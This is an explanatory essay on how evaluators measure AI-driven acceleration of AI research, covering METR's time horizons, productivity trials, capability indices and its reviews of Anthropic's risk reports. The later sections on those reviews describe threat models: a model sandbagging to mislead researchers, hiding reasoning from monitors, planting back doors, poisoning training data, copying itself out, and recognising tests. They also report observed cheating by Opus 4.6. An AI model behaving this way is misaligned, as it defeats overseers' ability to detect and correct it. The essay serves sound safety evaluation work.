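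The subject of the tasks also matters more when there are few of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* argued that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours on which to judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that the model solved none of them. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it for such contests, without making it much better at other software work. The larger suite and the private tasks make this harder, but METR acknowledges that the kinds of task common at a given length have a lot of influence on the measured horizon.

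Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them takes so many hours. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, even if everyone succeeded. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR already relies on too small a group of testers, drawn from its own circles. According to ErnestScribbler's check, a consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would move every horizon by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not account for the trend unless it changed with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

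The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score them, which keeps testing fast and consistent. But this favours AI, because developers can train their models with the same kind of automatic check, and reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to verify. Automatic scoring also misses some problems. METR's *Notes* report that when METR asked maintainers of software projects to judge code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark, they would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. They might object to code that works but is hard to maintain, which a program that checks only the output would not detect.

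Results from real workplaces are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

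Naam's ratios probably overstate METR's error. The longer figures are projections from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than direct measurements by METR. The two sides may also be timing different people. METR times newcomers, who could need several hours for work that an employee who knows the company's systems could do in one. Still, that difference would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its staff give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The evidence is strong that software horizons overstate the length of the jobs that a real company can safely hand to a model, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

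### Measuring judgement

Some of the abilities that matter most for automating AI research, such as choosing a promising question, cannot be scored by a program. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Among tasks with easily checked results, most of those that METR can afford to time people on are now too easy for current models. METR needs experts to judge each answer when the results are harder to check.

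METR responds to the first difficulty by using much longer tasks and accepting that most of the human times will be estimates. This lets the test measure more capable models, but it weakens the link to real human performance that made the measure easy to understand. If an expert guesses 80 hours for a task that would really take 40, the task appears twice as long as it is, and no one may ever do it to find out. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high would not.

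To test judgement, METR added open-ended tasks that people score. In one, models designed new evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR staff rated the designs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a rating METR called "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Even so, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

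These results suggest that models' judgement is improving but lags well behind their coding. They do not yet support a trend line like the one for software, because there are few such tasks and the scores depend on what the raters value. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is much harder to study, and especially to put numbers on. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

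METR had already tried something similar in its assessment of early 2026, which included eight open-ended challenges ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at software projects whose progress was easy to check. A single time horizon would hide this difference, which matters for both risk and research because an agent that can write a large program in an afternoon may still choose the wrong program to write.

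The time horizon also doesn't account for how much the agent spends, so a model that solves a task for $5 gets the same credit as one that needs $5,000. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed alternative measures that compare agents with people and account for how performance changes with spending. Such a measure would show whether an agent can do a task and when it can do it more cheaply than a person.

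## How can outsiders tell whether AI is speeding up AI research?

A long time horizon shows that a model can do difficult work in a test, but not how much faster a company's research moves once its staff have the model. To find that out, an evaluator also has to study people and organisations, and decide which of several quantities to measure.

### Task speed, value and model progress

*Task speed* is how much faster someone finishes a task with AI than without it. *Value* is how much more useful their total output becomes. *Model progress* is how quickly a developer's models improve. AI R&D acceleration is a change in model progress, but many published figures describe task speed, because it is much easier to time a task or ask someone how long it took.

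Speedups on individual tasks usually overstate the gain in value, partly because AI speeds up only some of a job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same week's work now takes 64% of a week, so the researcher can do just under 1.6 times as much. People also do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, but it may hardly matter to the project.

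More of the gain is lost between value and model progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use it more efficiently. If each accounted for half of past progress, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement would make models improve only 1.5 times as fast, and researchers would have to triple it to double model progress. Cotra estimates that the pace would have to rise 2.5 to 3 times. The lower figure would fit a case in which algorithms accounted for two-thirds of past progress.

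Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

r = √(L × E)

Here r is the pace of algorithmic improvement, L is the researchers' effective labour and E is the computing power for experiments, each as a multiple of its value without AI. If AI adds labour but no computing power, E stays at 1 and r is the square root of L, so tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling model progress takes four to nine times the labour at first, and perhaps ten times after some months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

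The same formula shows how a large gain in task speed can lead to a much smaller gain in the pace of model improvement. If AI lets researchers finish tasks three times as fast but raises the value of their work by a factor of only 1.5, algorithmic improvement speeds up by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. If algorithms account for half of progress, models then improve only about 11% faster, even though researchers could truthfully report working three times as fast.

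How much AI speeds up AI research depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, identifies two main limits on acceleration: a fixed amount of computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. It also argues that better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, which would ease these limits. In a July 2026 note on the economics of AI improving itself, METR (2026) added two more possible obstacles, shortages of data and of computing power for running models. It did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR is most uncertain about how much a more capable model increases the rate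 of algorithmic progress.

### Timing people with and without AI

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure task speed. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought it was making them roughly 20% faster.

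The slowdown result is now out of date because it came from the tools of early 2025. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed matters more today, because companies still rely on asking their staff how much AI helps.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the original group 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

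METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have had to do them without AI. One programmer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

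A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would halve the total, from 80 hours to 40. If the programmer kept the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial would show a saving of only 10%.

The results were also harder to interpret because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off too, and because programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw results show, but it can't say by how much. Such trials will get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who are willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with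 better pay, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The second design would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but those who depend most on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on respondents' ability to imagine working without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about task speed and, in three ways, about value. For example, respondents estimated how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

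The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The medians for value were much lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, as METR had expected. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged theirs. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also not representative. METR suggests that companies give priority to surveying managers or productivity researchers, whose answers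 may be better grounded and less biased than those of the people who do the work.

Developers' own surveys have been smaller and less careful. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about each of two Claude Opus models and polled 130 on Slack about Mythos Preview. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them, among other things.

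Anthropic estimated the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a literal 4x gain as AI being as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful, and would have expected much faster AI progress if they were.

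### Indicators from inside a company

Evaluators can rely less on opinion by looking at how a company spends its time, money and computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some appear below, each with a reason it might mislead.

| Indicator | What it might reveal | What else could change it |
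|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | AI has taken over coding, and people mostly check its work | A new project or a reorganisation |
| Number of researchers | The company makes faster progress without hiring | More computing power, or better luck with ideas |
| How the company divides its computing power | More of it goes to AI agents that do research | A change in business priorities |
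| Capital's share of research spending | Spending has moved from people to machines | Dearer chips, or larger training runs |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | The company trusts AI's judgement as well as its coding | Pressure to save time |

Because any one of these measures can change for an unrelated reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If a company's researchers stopped writing code and their number stayed flat, but its models still improved faster, AI would be a likely explanation. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources, but most of the other figures exist only inside the company. For sensitive measures, the paper suggests that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with the figures combined into industry-wide totals, or give outside auditors access.

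The amount of code staff produce is easier to collect but is a worse indicator. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

All of these indicators are indirect. An evaluator can also measure whether the company's models are improving faster and then ask why, as METR did at Anthropic.

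### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. The data also included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, according to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic withdrew one planned check, on how it divides computing power between safety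 and capabilities.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR first asked whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and then had to judge how much of the change came from AI.

**The index.** A single benchmark cannot track progress over several years, because later models solve nearly all of it. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, which uses a technique called item response theory. The technique gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results:

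expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When A equals D, the expected score is 50%. An old model and a new one can share a scale even if no single benchmark suits both, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used for each.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's published scores.

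METR compared how fast AECI scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The later period included unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR placed these on the same timeline as public models by using the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

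Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model's score rose from 100 to 110 in one year at the old rate, then from 110 to 129 the next year. The gains are 10 and 19 points, so the ratio is 1.9, and the second year brought almost as much progress as two years at the old rate. The confidence interval corresponds to a second-year gain of 15 to 28 points. Because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, only differences between scores have meaning, so a ratio of 1.9 does not mean that the new model is 1.9 times as capable as the old one.

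A steady slope on the index already represents rapid progress. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability, it used the logarithm of METR's time horizon so that this measure would also rise in roughly a straight line. Steady growth in the index therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. If that relationship held, a slope about twice as steep would mean that the horizon doubled about twice as often.

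The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Much of this range comes from assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Ability has no natural unit, so the distance the formula puts between two strong models depends on such an assumption. In the invented example, a different assumption might compress the top of the scale, lowering the third score from 129 to 121 while the first two stay at 100 and 110. The models' order and the tests they passed would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark results alone can't show which one is right.

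The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the rivals' scores a worse guide to real ability and give Anthropic's trend more weight.

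METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The exact value matters because Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to AI doubling the rate of progress.

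### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A company's models can improve faster for reasons other than AI's help with research, such as hiring more researchers, buying more chips or finding a better training method. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that estimate substantially uncertain.

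In the invented example, the index rose nine points more in the later year than in the earlier one. If AI caused 80% of that difference, it added about seven points. Without AI, the index would have risen by about 12 points in the later year, or 1.2 times the old rate.

Brinsa writes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In interviews, one researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, but that they tried many more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

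Some of the staff's own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, the average answer was that Anthropic's most capable internal model made people about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures are still compatible, because under Cotra's formula, 12 times the labour would speed up algorithmic improvement by a factor of about 3.5 and, if algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress by a factor of about 2.2. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it is weaker support than it looks, because the polls asked people about their own work, and the programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

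### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

METR said the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if AI is closer to automating research than it seems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR said the true figure could also be lower if other factors account for more of the change, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. In the invented example, if a normal earlier year would have brought 13 points instead of ten, the ratio would be about 1.5.

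METR also pointed out that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes it harder to tell how much better one strong model is than another. Even a perfect index would measure performance only on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far gains on those tasks carry over to other work.

Others have examined the published chart, and one dispute is whether Anthropic's models began to improve at a faster rate or made a single jump with Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of Anthropic model. The distinction matters because a faster rate may continue, while a single jump is weak evidence about the following year. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support the case for a jump with no change in slope, but the unreleased models make that case much harder to maintain. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

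There could have been both a jump and a lasting increase in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace has now roughly doubled, but was nearer 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. That is within the range METR said would not have surprised it.

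*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic used more computing power for Mythos Preview than its earlier trend suggested. If so, later models might fall back to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic may train its models harder for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would inflate its index scores. METR's finding on training compute counts against the first explanation, though dprkay notes that METR may have meant only that training compute had not started to grow faster, which would still allow for one unusually large model. METR saw the computing power figures, but readers of its public assessment can't use them to settle the question.

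The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

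METR's judgement is partly compatible with this explanation, since METR also thought other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. They disagree mainly about whether AI had become the main cause by October 2026. METR's reasons for thinking it had rest largely on redacted evidence. At least one Anthropic researcher whom METR quoted preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too. The public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is much stronger than the public evidence for the 80% figure.

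If METR is right about the cause, the result is also evidence about whether a shortage of computing power will hold research back. Progress roughly doubled even though Anthropic's training compute was not growing any faster. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck theory, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. A bottleneck could still take effect later, once researchers have many more ideas than they can test. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for such limits and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

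### Asking AI to do the research itself

An evaluator can also run a test that doesn't depend on a company's records, by giving AI agents a real research question and seeing how well they answer it without human help. This measures the agents' own research ability only if they have never seen the answer, so the evaluator needs questions whose answers nobody has published.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research, using a method called shadow evaluation that MINT Research describes in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave the agents the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, access to specialised chips and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged whether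 the agents' results were good enough to publish.

Two papers are a small sample, and the method tests whether agents can carry a piece of research from the question to a finished result, whereas METR's findings at Anthropic are mainly about AI helping people do research. If implementing an idea used to take two days and now takes an hour, researchers can try far more ideas, even if the model would have chosen the wrong ones by itself.

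## How do evaluators check a developer's own claim that its risks are low?

Judging whether a model is safe to use takes an argument as well as test results and acceleration estimates. Anthropic makes this argument in its risk reports. METR has reviewed parts of these reports since October 2025, usually with access to some of the unpublished evidence. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but often thought Anthropic had not given good enough reasons.

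### What METR looks for

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

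The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considered nine ways these models could cause disaster, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying themselves out of the company. For each one, Anthropic listed what made harm less likely and estimated how much each factor helped. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

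METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges each main claim in three ways:

- *adequacy of information*: whether Anthropic explains the evidence clearly, without gaps it could easily fill;
- *analytical rigour*: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is as confident as the evidence allows;
- *agreement*: whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or from other sources.

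METR can therefore agree with a developer's claim even if the report argues for it poorly. Suppose a restaurant owner argues that the kitchen must be clean because no customer has fallen ill. An inspector might find the kitchen clean and still reject the argument, because a dirty kitchen can also go a month without making anyone ill. Similarly, a developer that relies on a bad argument while its models are safe may keep relying on it when they are not.

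METR also grades the problems it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim less certain but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it.

If Anthropic has removed text from the public version, METR looks at how much is missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons are sound, and whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests against the public's. It also checks whether the missing text matters to any of its disagreements with Anthropic.

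| Review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | How good did METR find the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not negligible | Yes | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Yes | Clear evidence, significant gaps in the reasoning |
| May 2026, automated research | Risk very low | Yes, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
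| October 2026, misalignment | Risk low | Yes, as a best guess | Far from enough to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk low, research not yet twice as fast | On the risk, yes; the threshold was plausibly crossed | "Roughly two" would have been more informative |

### Disputes that Anthropic settled in private

For the pilot, METR read the full report and a draft of the review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a higher danger threshold. It then asked about weak points and had to rely on Anthropic to answer truthfully. Its questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing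 complaint about the report.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not pursue a complex deception without leaving signs in its chain of thought. METR accepted this for complicated plans, which a model needs to work out in writing, but not for simple ones, because a model might act on a misaligned "instinct" without writing it down. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of the model's limited abilities, and the possibility only slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion.

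Some of METR's smaller objections were to evidence that did not bear on the claim. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by sandbagging, because the company would then use it less. METR replied that such a model might sandbag to mislead researchers about the trend in abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

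Anthropic revised its report in response to the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic corrected. METR found the redactions justified but asked Anthropic to summarise one, which concerned how Anthropic knew that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

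In March 2026, METR applied the same method to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found no critical issues. But it was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

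METR doubted the claim because many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and Opus 4.6 may have recognised them as artificial. METR had also seen the model cheat and misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the milder cases, so it could have missed worse ones too.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had not shown what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic's main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Anthropic also made few testable predictions about long tasks, and it had not used extra training to find out how well the model could conceal its reasoning.

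METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and they never get it for models they don't release.

Anthropic's private answers removed some objections and weakened others. For example, METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though its staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

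Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. In another answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

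METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. Readers could therefore see what METR thought of the case before Anthropic improved it.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

METR next reviewed a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR received additional non-public material and used some information from an earlier review. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

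The staff survey was a large part of the problem because it was small and its questions were coarse. If one in six employees at a company believed a model could replace a junior researcher, all 16 people in a random sample would still say no about 5% of the time. A yes-or-no question also would not distinguish a model that is nowhere near replacing a researcher from one that almost can.

A larger survey would reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of a mistake that most people share, like the one the programmers made in METR's 2025 trial. Anthropic's summary of the results had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which makes a difference in so small a survey.

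METR also thought the argument overlooked an important danger. Anthropic had asked whether a model could automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. A survey about replacing people could miss this speedup completely. If researchers keep their jobs but work several times as fast, a company may reach dangerous models much sooner than its safety staff expect.

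METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any such area. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, but still useful because many people had access to Opus 4.6 and could have tried. A company that succeeded might have kept it private.

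METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people with better questions and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review to account for them. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Otherwise, a developer could submit a weak argument, repair it with the reviewer's help, and be judged only on the repaired version.

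### October 2026: low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long and raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also describes Anthropic as less confident in its rating for automated research, because models now do too well on the company's best tests for the results to show the models' limits.

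Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about does little expected harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining misalignment. For unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, it claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

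Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can make a strong case together only if they do not share a weakness.

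Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if both fail when a model recognises that it is being tested, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that both miss it could be close to one in ten. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

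Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

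An argument from limited abilities does not depend on the model's goals. A model that loses track of its work after an hour cannot run a secret project for several weeks. Evaluators can also test for such limits directly, whereas to show that a model is well aligned, they have to predict how it will behave in new situations, including ones with no apparent oversight.

But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. In the pilot report, Anthropic could point to clear errors by Opus 4 on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that even a model that could reliably do hour-long software tasks would probably be far below the level needed for sabotage. The margin was much smaller for Opus 4.6, released a few months later, which had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A 50% success rate on tasks of that length still falls short of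 doing them reliably.

By June, METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5, but it saw the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model also chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These failures are evidence that Mythos 5 could not reliably run a long research project alone, but they are much less reassuring about the next model, which may not make the same mistakes.

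To be good at sabotage, a model with a long time horizon would also need to plan around opponents and avoid detection, and METR had found agents much weaker at these two skills than at easily checked software work. The margin of safety may therefore last longer than one would expect from the time horizon alone. Once that margin is gone, Anthropic will have to rely on alignment training and safeguards, which METR did not think were the main reasons for the low risk in 2026.

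### November 2026: is research already twice as fast?

A developer can also set a threshold in advance and promise to respond when its models cross it. This avoids an argument about how much danger is too much at the moment when stopping would be most expensive. It works only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed the threshold and is willing to admit it.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for automated research, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources. Because AI can speed up research without replacing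 researchers, such a threshold can catch the kind of danger METR thought the February report had missed.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research, but Brinsa reported that it privately considered a doubling plausible. METR's figure from one of the private indicators was 1.97.

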